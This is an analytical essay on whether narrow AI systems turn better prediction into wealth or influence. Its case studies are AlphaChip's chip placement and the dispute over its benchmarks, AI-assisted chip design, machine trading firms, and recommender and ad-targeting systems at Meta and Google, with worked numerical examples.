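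Engineers divide a chip into blocks. A block may contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and up to a few million standard cells, which are tiny logic circuits. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. A good placement leaves enough room for all the wires and keeps them short, so signals arrive sooner and use less power. There are too many possible arrangements to check them all.

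Google's program, AlphaChip, treats this as a game for one player. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains that it starts with a blank grid and places one component at a time, with a neural network choosing each position. Once the last macro is down, a conventional program arranges clusters of standard cells around the macros and scores the layout:

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

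These are the weights from the main outside test. Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how many wires need the same space. The reward is the negative of the cost, so training favours choices that lead to a low cost.

No wires exist at this stage, so the program estimates their length. For each set of points that a wire must connect, it takes the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains them. Points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6) need a rectangle 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8. The program adds up these estimates and scales the total to make it comparable with the other two terms.

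AlphaChip is pre-trained on older chip blocks before it lays out a new one. Google used 20 blocks from its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it uses to train and run its AI models. On an open-source processor called Ariane, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result the pre-trained one reached in six.

Unlike the result of a Go game, the score a chip-layout AI optimizes is only a stand-in for what its owner wants. A chip's real speed and power use depend on the finished design, in which other software has placed every cell and routed every wire.

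### Was it superhuman?

Google's researchers wrote in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones in power, performance and area. That is a weaker claim than "superhuman", the word Google now uses. They tested the program on five TPU blocks and reported that it also beat RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing, a 1980s method that makes small random changes to a layout. Annealing accepts some changes that make the layout worse at first, to avoid getting stuck, and becomes stricter over time.

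Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment because the TPU blocks are secret. In 2023 a team from the University of California, San Diego tested Google's public code on open designs and reported at the International Symposium on Physical Design that human designers, annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence all did better. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) combined these results with an unpublished paper by a second team at Google and reached the same conclusion. The computer scientist Patrick Madden calculates in *Updates Spark Uproar*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AlphaChip's layouts needed 35% more wiring than RePlAce's, while annealing's needed 17% more.

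In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the UCSD team had run their method incorrectly. They said the team had skipped the practice on older blocks, which they compared to testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. They also said it had used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, used half as many graphics chips, stopped training too early, and tested designs in older manufacturing technologies. They added that in a blind internal study in 2020, AlphaChip had beaten two leading commercial tools by 13 to 4 and 15 to 1, not counting ties. Vendors' licences forbid publishing such comparisons, so outsiders cannot check this one.

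Most of the people in this dispute have a stake in it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped create AlphaChip. They point out that Markov co-wrote the unpublished paper he relied on, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Andrew Kahng, the senior author at UCSD, helped create RePlAce. *Nature* investigated the complaints and in 2024 published an addendum rather than a retraction. That counts against the most serious accusations, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip is better than the alternatives.

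The technical objections were reasonable, and the UCSD team has since answered most of them. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a paper they have since brought up to date as of November 2025, started from the practised network that Google released in 2024. They ran 256 collectors, trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggest and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. This is how the methods compared on one of those designs, which has 324 macros:

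| Method | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 27.2 | 1,402 | 113 |
| Simulated annealing | 26.9 | 1,402 | 10 |
| RePlAce | 26.2 | 1,387 | 0.6 |
| Human designer | 24.6 | 1,354 | under 12 |
| Cadence | 23.3 | 1,343 | 1.1 |

On the small Ariane processor, AlphaChip produced shorter wires than the human designer in two of three technologies. It also beat annealing on total timing violations in more than half of the nine comparisons. But human designers did better on five of the six larger designs, and annealing produced shorter wires in seven of the nine comparisons. On one large design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with 900 for annealing and fewer than 3 for Cadence.

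The scoring formula may be part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues took 30 good AlphaChip layouts of one design and checked whether those with better scores made better finished chips. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.40 for wire length and 0.32 for power, but below 0.1 for both measures of timing. A program that gets better at improving this score may therefore not produce faster chips.

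Public benchmarks can show whether AlphaChip beats other methods on the same designs, and so far it mostly has not. However, the UCSD team left out a newer option that combines AlphaChip with a modern conventional placer, because it wanted to test the original claims. Google could run its best internal version on the public designs, but when Communications of the ACM asked for benchmark results in 2024, Google supplied none. Newer research has not shown that AlphaChip is better either. *See it to Place it* (2026) uses public designs to test a different program, which takes guidance from Google's general model Gemini. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still describes the link between macro positions and final chip quality as an open problem.

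AlphaChip is probably not superhuman at macro placement in general. It may well have beaten Google's engineers on Google's own blocks, which resemble the ones it was trained on, but public tests can't determine whether it did.

### What did Google gain?

Google has used AlphaChip for a growing share of its TPUs. Goldie and colleagues report when it was used and for how many blocks, and Google has published how much it reduced wire length on average compared with its engineers' layouts.

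| Chip | Design sent for manufacture | AlphaChip blocks | Reduction in wire length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 | 4.5% |
| Trillium | October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% |

Google also used seven AlphaChip layouts in Axion, a general-purpose processor for its data centres. Markov suspects that Google used the layouts mainly to support its own research, on blocks where quality hardly mattered. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project. They say the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after measurements favoured them. Repeated use by cautious engineers is good evidence that the layouts were at least adequate, but not that a commercial tool would have done worse.

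The power savings are likely to be smaller than the wire savings. In the UCSD tests, Cadence's layouts had 9% to 34% less wire than AlphaChip's and used between 2% more and 8% less power. Even at the most favourable ratio of power savings to wire savings among those designs, wires 6.2% shorter would cut a block's power by only about 3.5%.

A TPU's value also depends on its architecture, its memory, the factory that makes it, the network that connects thousands of chips and the software that keeps them in use. Google was using TPUs in its data centres by 2015, five years before AlphaChip. AI layout therefore can't have created Google's lead in designing its own AI chips, though it may have helped a little to maintain that lead.

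Google also released much of the method when it published AlphaChip's code in 2022, and MediaTek, a large Taiwanese chip designer, has extended it for its own products. AlphaChip's two lead researchers, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, left Google in 2022. Richard Ho, whom Google DeepMind credits as a co-author, now runs OpenAI's hardware programme.

AlphaEvolve, Google's code-improving system, has brought more clearly measured savings. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also sped up an important calculation in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. In chip design, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google planned to use the result in a future TPU. Engineers could read the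 scheduling rule and verified that the circuit still worked.

These small percentages are valuable to Google because it already owns so many machines. If those machines had cost $100 billion (a round number for illustration), 0.7% of them would be worth $700 million. The same percentage saving would be almost worthless to a company without such machines.

### Are general models better at it?

General models now work on more of a chip's design than AlphaChip did. AlphaChip arranges the parts of a circuit without changing the circuit itself, whereas a language model can rewrite the code that describes the circuit.

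OpenAI used its models to help design Jalapeño, its first chip. It began with GPT-4o in early 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's results. The models proposed changes to adders, multipliers and other small circuits. One new multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the changes reduced the cell area of the chip's vector units by about 13% and of its matrix units by about 10%. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

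The whole chip shrank by less than that. If those units filled 40% of it (a hypothetical figure), its area would have shrunk by 4–5%.

OpenAI's work with AMD, the second-largest maker of AI graphics chips, is a harder test, because AMD's engineers had already optimised the designs heavily. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% on important blocks of AMD's leading graphics chip. OpenAI compares this to making a year of normal progress in under five months. The gain on AMD's next processor was below 10%. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture and is keeping others for later versions. The 14% figure is the best result, not the average, so the gain for a whole chip is unknown.

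People still did much of the work on Jalapeño. OpenAI's engineers designed the core of the chip, and the chip company Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI (2026) says the project went from design to production in nine months and that its models sped up the work. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, accepts this but also credits a large budget, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team. Nobody has built the same chip without AI, so we can't infer from the nine-month schedule how much time the models saved.

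Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that Jalapeño is not designed for training new models, and that OpenAI still relies heavily on Nvidia for this. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have their own AI chips, and Anthropic is starting to design one. According to Tom's Hardware, Jalapeño can purportedly beat current chips from Nvidia and AMD, but nobody yet knows how it will compare with their next ones.

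OpenAI is also sharing its work on AI chip design. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that OpenAI is building a model with Synopsys to operate chip-design software. Synopsys supplies much of the industry, so any advantage from the model is likely to spread to OpenAI's competitors.

AlphaChip's reputation has so far brought its creators, Goldie and Mirhoseini, more visible rewards than its layouts have brought Google. They founded Ricursive Intelligence to speed up chip design with AI, and investors valued it at $4 billion in January 2026. They too have moved towards general models. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a language model that the company trained from scratch for $32 million. The model scored 80.5% on a test of coding agents, and a private variant runs the company's chip-design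 platform. Ricursive says it built the model to begin "closing the loop" between AI and hardware. It has shown that it can train a good coding model cheaply, but it has not published any measured improvement to a chip or said how much its engineers contribute to a design.

### How large is the feedback from layout?

The UCSD results give a rough idea of how much a company could gain from better macro placement alone. In the nine comparisons, the lowest-power layout used 0.4% to 8% less power than AlphaChip's. Where the target clock speed is public, the fastest layout could run up to 12% faster than AlphaChip's, though timing results are noisy and some of that difference is probably luck.

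Suppose the computing available to a leading AI company grows fourfold a year (an assumed rate). If better layouts let it do a fraction g more computing with the same power, the improvement is worth

365 × ln(1 + g) / ln 4

days of normal growth. A 3.5% saving in power allows about 3.6% more computing, which is worth nine days. Even a 20% gain, which is larger than any of the differences above, would be worth only seven weeks.

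The feedback could still matter if each improvement led to another. Say that a gain g in computing makes the AI better at layout, which brings a further gain of r × g, then r² × g, and so on. The total is

g / (1 − r)

If g is 3.6%, the total is 4% when r is 0.1 and 7.2% when r is 0.5. The gains grow without limit only if r reaches 1, meaning that each gain leads to another at least as large. For layout, r is probably close to zero. AlphaChip used 24 times as much computing as annealing on one large design and still produced a layout with 15% more wire, so a few per cent more computing is unlikely to help much. Layout can also only improve so much, because the components take up space and the wires between them can't shrink to nothing.

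Faster design might help more than better layouts. Google says AlphaChip does in hours what takes people weeks or months. Google sent the three TPU designs in the table for manufacture about 13 months apart. If AlphaChip took four weeks off that cycle, each new generation would arrive about 7% sooner, provided that layout was the step delaying the chip. Often it won't be, since engineers must also design the circuits, check them and wait for the factory.

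General models can speed up several of those steps, so the feedback from chip design as a whole could be much larger than the feedback from layout. Jalapeño might contribute to that feedback even though OpenAI didn't build it for training, because when models learn by trial and error, much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which is the kind of work an inference chip does. But TSMC makes chips for Google, Nvidia and AMD as well as Jalapeño, so a company that designs chips faster than its rivals still has to compete with them for manufacturing capacity.

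## Has machine trading turned better prediction into lasting wealth or influence?

A trading firm can turn a better forecast of a share price into money within seconds, without first building a factory or running a clinical trial. It can then spend the money on staff, computers, companies and political campaigns. If narrow superhuman skill easily becomes power, there should be evidence of that in trading.

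### In what sense are trading systems superhuman?

Trading programs most clearly outperform people in speed. Until the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most transactions. Today a program can win a trade by reacting a few millionths of a second before its rivals, while a person needs about a fifth of a second to react. Programs also track far more instruments than a person can. XTX Markets, a London trading firm, forecasts prices for over 50,000 shares, bonds, currencies and other instruments.

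Programs can also make money from edges too small for a person to notice. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, quote Robert Mercer, a former head of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies: "We're right 50.75 percent of the time". Suppose the bets are independent and each wins or loses the same amount. After 100 bets, a trader with Mercer's success rate is only slightly more likely to be ahead than behind. After 10,000 bets, the chance of being ahead is about 93%, and after 100,000, the chance of being behind is about one in a million. Real bets are riskier because one piece of news can make many of them lose at once.

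It is much less clear that programs beat people at judging what a company will be worth in five years. Such bets are few and take years to settle, so a program has little data to learn from and its owner can't easily tell skill from luck.

### The Medallion fund

Renaissance's Medallion fund is the strongest example of turning prediction into wealth. James Simons, a mathematician and former code-breaker, founded the firm in 1982 to find patterns in prices. From 1988 to 2018 Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees and never had a losing year. The finance professor Bradford Cornell asked in the title of a 2020 paper whether it was "the ultimate counterexample" to the theory that nobody can consistently beat the market. He had "never seen anything like it" in the thousands of papers he had read on investment performance, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion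 Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. The fund is secretive, so the return figures come from a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, and outsiders can't tell how much of the record is due to anything we would now call AI.

A return of 66% a year can't continue for long if the owner reinvests the profits. Guo and Liu (2024) point out in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?* that, at that rate, Medallion's initial $20 million would have grown to $374 trillion by the end of 2020. That is seven times the value of the US stock market. Medallion's actual profits over the 31 years were a little over $100 billion, because Renaissance kept the fund at about $5.2 billion from 2002 to 2009 and about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018, and paid out the rest. If the money paid out had earned nothing, the original investment would have grown by 31.8% a year.

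Simons removed the last outside investors in 2005. The Wealth Advisor, a trade publication, reports that he had found that too much capital would reduce the fund's returns. The annual figures in Guo and Liu's paper don't show this clearly. Returns averaged 81% a year when the fund was smaller and 72% when it was larger, but two exceptional years, 2007 and 2008, account for the difference. Still, profits did not grow steadily after 2010, and Renaissance presumably stopped adding money before returns fell noticeably.

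Outsiders can still invest in Renaissance's other funds, which also use its computer models. Cornell called their returns "relatively mundane and in no way comparable to Medallion", and in early 2020 they trailed Medallion by 17 to 19 percentage points, according to Institutional Investor. The best known, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund, gained 22.7% in 2024, its best year since 2011. Taub (2025), in *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*, puts its gain for the first eleven months of 2025 at only 2.34%. The fund's assets fell from nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020 to just under $20 billion by late 2025, Institutional Investor reports. Renaissance has therefore not been able to repeat Medallion's record with larger sums.

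### Why more money stops helping

Large trades run into the problem that buying a share pushes up its price. A common rule of thumb is that a trade of size Q moves the price by σ√(Q/V), where V is the value of the shares that change hands in a day and σ is the size of a typical daily price change. If the trader's prediction is worth α, meaning the percentage gain it would bring without this cost, the profit is

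Q(α − σ√(Q/V))

Take a share with daily trading of $1 billion and a typical daily change of 2%, and a prediction worth 0.2%.

| Size of trade | Price impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.06% | $1,400 |
| $4.4 million | 0.13% | $3,000 |
| $8 million | 0.18% | $1,700 |
| $10 million | 0.20% | $0 |
| $20 million | 0.28% | −$16,600 |

Profit is greatest at

Q = V(2α/3σ)²

which is about $4.4 million here. A trader with a billion dollars to spend can't make any more from this opportunity than one with $4.4 million. At the best size, the price impact uses up two-thirds of the edge, and the profit is

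4Vα³ / 27σ²

Profit depends on the cube of α, so doubling the edge multiplies profit by eight, from about $3,000 to about $24,000. Better prediction therefore pays much better than extra capital. But each opportunity is still small. To match Medallion's 2018 profit of $7.6 billion with trades that each earn about $3,000, a fund would need about 10,000 of them every trading day.

The formula is only a rough guide, and it assumes that no other trader has the same prediction. If a rival finds the same pattern, both traders' buying pushes up the price, so traders have good reason to keep such findings secret. The formula applies to traders who seek out someone to buy from. Firms that wait for others to trade with them are limited instead by how much other people want to trade.

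### How much do electronic trading firms earn?

The largest electronic trading firms are mainly market makers, which offer to buy and sell throughout the day and earn the small gap between the two prices. They need predictions because they lose money if the price falls before they can resell what they have bought.

These firms' revenues have grown enormously. Jane Street, with only 3,500 employees, took in $39.6 billion in 2025, a Wall Street record, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). That is about $11 million per employee, and 11% more than the bank JPMorgan Chase earned from trading. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026) gives Citadel Securities' 2025 revenue as $12.2 billion. The firm made over $15 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and now handles more than a third of share trades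 by US retail investors, according to 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026). The Dutch firm Optiver earned €4.6 billion in 2025.

But revenue is a poor measure of skill at prediction. Citadel Securities pays brokers to send it their customers' orders, and in the third quarter of 2025 it paid $123 million for orders in ordinary shares alone, according to Global Trading's *Citadel Securities, IMC paid US$420m for retail flows as options surged*. Wars, changing expectations about interest rates and swings in AI shares have also led people to trade more. Jane Street's revenue figure includes gains on long-term investments, such as its early stakes in Anthropic and the computing company CoreWeave.

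XTX is the best evidence that machine learning itself makes money, since it says machine learning produces its price forecasts. It had more than 25,000 graphics chips when it reported its 2024 results, according to Finance Magnates' *XTX Markets Posts 50% Profit Jump to £1.28 Billion on Trading Surge*. Chmiel (2026), in *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025*, puts the combined profit of its main UK companies at £1.71 billion. XTX has fewer than 200 full-time staff, so it must rely heavily on software. But volatile markets also helped XTX, and its revenue doesn't show how much less it would have earned with simpler statistics.

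Jane Street's results in July 2026 show how different its short-term trading is from its other investments. The firm lost about $15 billion that month, its first monthly loss in about a decade. eFinancialCareers' *What a Jane Street partner said about losing $15bn in July alone* attributes up to $7 billion of this to a stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet on AI companies. Most of the rest came from other AI-related shares and losing bets in Asian markets. But a partner wrote in an internal note that the firm's short-term trading "seems more profitable than ever", according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026).

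One bad month doesn't prove that Jane Street is bad at long-term investing, especially as similar investments had helped it to its record year. Even after the loss, its 2026 revenue had passed $40 billion by mid-August. But its longer bets don't show superhuman judgement, and people rather than machines may well have chosen them.

### Races measured in millionths of a second

Some trading profits depend on being first rather than on knowing more. Suppose the price of contracts on a share index jumps in Chicago. Related shares in London are now slightly too cheap, and every firm with a fast data feed knows it. The first program to reach the London exchange buys from sellers who have not yet cancelled their old offers.

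Ordinary market data record only the winners of these races. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill obtained the roughly 2.2 billion messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other over 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel in the same share, at the same price and at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

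Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute between trading firms for each of Britain's 100 largest listed companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in those shares, and six firms won 82% of them. An average race was worth about £2, but the total came to around £60 million a year in Britain. They estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how close together the attempts must be to count as a race. The estimate applies British data from 2015 to other countries and leaves out currencies, bonds and options.

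The winners' profits come at the expense of other traders. Market makers who risk losing these races protect themselves by offering everyone slightly worse prices, and eliminating the races would cut this cost of trading by an estimated 17%. Individual savers would barely notice, since the races cost about 42p for every £10,000 traded. The firms have to keep paying for faster equipment to keep up with each other. In about a decade, they went from competing over thousandths of a second to competing over millionths, and some now use microwave links between cities.

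The value of a program's superhuman reaction time depends on a trading rule that people made and could change. If an exchange collected orders for a fraction of a second and then processed them together, traders would compete on price instead of speed, and reacting faster would be worth very little.

### Can language models trade?

Language models have general abilities that the older trading programs lack, so they might be better at long-term judgement. Several tests in 2025 let them trade in live markets, where they could not have memorised the outcomes.

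*When Agents Trade* (2025) compared four designs of trading agent in shares and cryptocurrencies, using different language models. The design affected the results more than the choice of model did, and some designs took much larger risks than others. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran models for 50 days in the stock market and in prediction markets, where people bet on events. Models that did well in one did not necessarily do well in the other, and models that scored high on a popular general ranking of chatbots did not reliably trade better. *AI-Trader* (2025) tested six models on US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, leaving each agent to find and check its own information, and reported "critical limitations".

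These tests are too short to reveal much about skill. A model that beat the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year would be superb. If its results typically fluctuated by 20 points a year around that average, then over 50 trading days it would be expected to gain 2 points on the market, with fluctuations of about 9. It would finish behind the market in roughly 41% of such tests, and a researcher would need about 16 years of results to be reasonably sure of its skill. Neither a good nor a poor result is therefore strong evidence of whether a model can trade. The tests are more informative about behaviour, such as how much risk an agent takes. Much stronger models have also come out since.

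Even a model that traded brilliantly would face the same limits on trade size. If everyone could use it, prices would soon reflect its predictions, leaving little to gain.

### Has the wealth become influence?

Trading has made some people rich enough to matter in politics. Mercer was one of the most important donors behind Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, while Simons gave heavily to the Democrats. Ken Griffin, who founded Citadel Securities, is among the largest Republican donors. It is hard to say how many votes or laws any of them changed. Mercer and Simons both owed much of their wealth to Medallion, but they used it to support opposite sides, and the fund's trading systems played no part in that choice.

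Medallion also gave Renaissance power over its own staff. The firm fired an employee, David Magerman, after he objected strongly to Mercer's politics. When he sued, it settled by giving him access to the fund, according to a review of Zuckerman's book published by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. The reviewer calls the right to invest in Medallion perhaps the greatest employment perk known and says it held the firm together.

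The firms' most direct interest is in the market's rules. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the winners of speed races have a strong incentive to keep things as they are, and quote an industry lobbyist who called widespread racing of this kind "a myth". In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed making firms compete for many retail orders one at a time. Citadel Securities opposed the plan, and the commission dropped it in 2025. Lobbying may have contributed to that decision, but the government had also changed and was withdrawing many other proposals. The firms don't all want the same rules. XTX would like more order-by-order competition in the US.

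Trading firms can also use their profits to buy stakes in other industries, as Jane Street has done with AI companies. This gets around the limit on each trade by giving firms a use for money they can no longer put into trading. But these investments play out over years rather than milliseconds, so Jane Street has to choose them well without the advantage that made it rich. Its total revenue is still small compared with what Google or Meta earns from advertising.

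Most of the gains have gone to a small number of owners and employees. Alex Gerko, XTX's founder, owns about 75% of the firm. The move to electronic markets also benefited the public by making trading cheaper, although most of that improvement came before about 2005. XTX owed around £580 million in corporation tax in 2025, or about 0.7% of the British total, according to City AM's calculation in *Alex Gerko's XTX paid more than £500m in corporation tax in 2025*. The firm also committed more than £150 million to charity that year, with a focus on mathematics education and research.

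## Did recommender and ad-targeting systems turn prediction into power?

If any narrow AI has brought its owner power, it is probably the kind that targets adverts and recommends content. Meta and Alphabet together earned about $145 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, more than three and a half times what the trading firm Jane Street took in over its record year. Trading firms run out of profitable trades because their own buying pushes up the price. Predicting which advert someone will click has no such limit, since showing a shoe advert to one runner doesn't make the next runner less interested in shoes. Similar software chooses the posts, videos and news stories that billions of people see.

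### How a feed chooses posts

A recommender system picks what to show each user from far more material than anyone could look through. Twitter, now called X, published much of its code in 2023. The first stage was candidate retrieval, a quick and rough search that cut hundreds of millions of posts to about 1,500, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A neural network then estimated the probability that the user would like, repost, reply to or report each one. The program multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results:

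score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply) − 369 × P(report) + …

A holiday photo that a user has a 10% chance of liking and a 0.2% chance of replying to would score 0.050 + 0.027, or 0.077. A furious political post might have a 4% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. It would score 0.020 + 0.135 − 0.037, or 0.118, so it would appear higher in the feed even though the user is less than half as likely to like it. Giving a reply 27 times the weight of a like produces this ranking whether or not anyone intends it.

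### How an ad auction works

Adverts compete for space in the feed through an auction that takes place each time someone opens the app. The platform ranks them by a formula of this kind:

score = bid × predicted response rate + quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a response such as a click. Multiplying it by the chance of that response gives the expected value of showing the advert once. The quality term reflects how users are likely to react to the advert, so an annoying one needs a higher bid to win.

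Suppose a luggage firm bids $3 a click, a shoe shop bids $2, and their adverts are of equal quality. The winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have won, though the exact payment rule differs between platforms. Runners click on the luggage advert 1% of the time and the shoe advert 3%.

A crude system that used a 2% click rate for every advert would show runners the luggage advert, because its bid is higher, and charge $2 a click. A thousand runners would click 10 times and bring in $20. A better system would use the true click rates and score the luggage at 3 cents and the shoes at 6 cents. The shoe shop would win and pay $1 a click, since $1 × 3% matches the luggage firm's 3 cents. A thousand runners would click 30 times and bring in $30.

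But better prediction doesn't always raise revenue. Suppose the rates are reversed for travellers, who click on luggage 3% of the time and on shoes 1%. The crude system earns $60 from a thousand travellers, and the better one earns only $20 because the shoe shop no longer competes seriously for them. Revenue over both groups falls from $80 to $50, and the benefit of better prediction goes to the advertisers.

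If a second luggage firm and a second shoe shop join and make the same bids as the first two, the crude system earns $120 from the two groups and the better one earns $150. Accurate targeting therefore pays best on a platform with many competing advertisers, and Meta and Google have millions of them.

Advertisers may also spend more when their adverts work better. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026), Meta reported that businesses using its AI assistant's recommendations got nearly 5% more conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) at the same cost per conversion. They increased their spending by 9% compared with similar businesses that didn't use the recommendations. Businesses that take up a new tool may have been planning to grow anyway, so the tool may not have caused all of the increase.

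### In what sense are these systems superhuman?

No group of people could do this work. In 2023, Twitter ran its ranking program about 5 billion times a day and scored 1,500 posts each time, for a total of 7.5 trillion scores a day. A person scoring one post a second for eight hours a day would score 28,800, so Twitter would have needed about 260 million people. Meta's apps are much larger. *Meta’s Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts their daily users at 3.6 billion.

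Any single prediction is much less impressive. Meta (2025) describes clicks and conversions as very sparse among the billions of times people see its adverts each day. If a model correctly raises its estimate of the chance of a click from 1% to 1.5%, there is still a 98.5% chance that the person won't click.

Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell reported in 2015 that a model using people's Facebook likes could predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. It was more accurate than a friend with about 70 likes, and more accurate than a spouse with about 300. This is some evidence that a model could also beat a close friend at guessing what one person wants on one evening, but the friend might still do better, because predicting questionnaire answers is a different skill from predicting purchases.

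The earnings per person are small as well. Meta's advertising revenue comes to about 19 cents a day for each daily user.

### How much of the money comes from better prediction?

Meta's advertising revenue rose 26% to $63.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026, EconoTimes reports. Alphabet's was about $82 billion, according to *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%* (Rijo, 2026). *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) attributes $63.35 billion of that to search and related services. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is private and doesn't publish its advertising revenue, but press reports put its total revenue for 2024 at about $155 billion.

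Meta showed 10% more adverts than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. Better prediction could have contributed to both, by keeping people in the apps longer and by making each advert more valuable. A stronger economy or more advertisers could also have contributed. Meta did not say how much of the growth came from AI.

Google's growth relied more on volume. Paid clicks rose 8% and cost per click rose 4%, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026).

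Meta does publish gains from particular models. Meta (2026) says a larger ranking model, launched on Instagram in late 2025, raised conversions by 3% and the click rate by 5% among the users it targeted. In an August post on models that learn from the sequence of a person's past actions, Meta (2026) reports cumulative gains of 6% in conversions on Instagram and 3% on Facebook.

The largest figures are for GEM, a model that learns from all of Meta's apps and passes what it has learned to the smaller models that choose adverts in real time. Li and colleagues, engineers at Meta, say GEM raised conversions by 18.9% and the click rate by 12%. But Rijo (2026) points out in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* that Meta did not give the baseline, the period or the method of measurement.

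These differences greatly affect the estimate. If advertisers paid in proportion to conversions, a 6% gain in conversions would explain less than half of the 14% rise in Meta's prices, while an 18.9% gain in one year would more than account for it. The smaller figures seem a safer guide to what one improved model adds. Even 3% of Meta's advertising revenue is about $1.9 billion a quarter.

The gain from having a ranking system at all is larger. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, researchers replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a tenth less on Instagram than users who kept the ranked feed. The effect is substantial, but most of the time people spent on the apps did not depend on ranking. The experiment may understate how much prediction contributes to revenue,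 because it did not make ad targeting worse.

Three other advantages help to explain the rest:

- **Data.** In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission to track them across other companies' apps. Many refused. Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, or more than 8% of its revenue that year, although its engineers were as skilled as before.
- **Distribution.** Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, largely to be the default search engine on Apple's devices. It would hardly have paid so much if people always sought out the best predictions for themselves.
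- **Network effects.** People join a social network because their friends are on it. This matters less than it used to. A US judge noted in 2025 that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, looking at posts from friends.

TikTok is the best evidence that a recommender can make up for the lack of a friend network, because it attracted hundreds of millions of people without needing to know who their friends were. But ByteDance also bought Musical.ly, an app that already had a large American audience, and reportedly spent about $1 billion on advertising in 2018 alone.

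These advantages depend on one another, so the revenue can't be split into a fixed share for each. Good recommendations keep people using an app, and their behaviour provides the data for the next model. This loop is also one reason platforms are hard to copy.

### Can a feed change what people think?

Selling more shoes is a fairly mild form of influence, and many people worry more that those who control a feed can change its users' political views. Several large experiments have tested whether they can.

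| Experiment | What changed | Participants | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological feed for three months | 23,391 and 21,373 | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | About a third less content from like-minded sources for three months | 23,377 | None detected |
| X, 2024 | Hostile political posts moved down or up for a week | 1,256 | About 2 points out of 100 in feelings towards the other party |
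| X, 2023 | Ranked feed turned on or off for seven weeks | 4,965 | More conservative views on some issues when turned on, no effect when turned off |

Academics ran the 2020 experiments in cooperation with Meta and published the first results in 2023. The chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook it also showed them less uncivil language. The researchers found no significant change in users' polarisation or political attitudes. A further experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. People learned less about the news, but their attitudes again did not change detectably.

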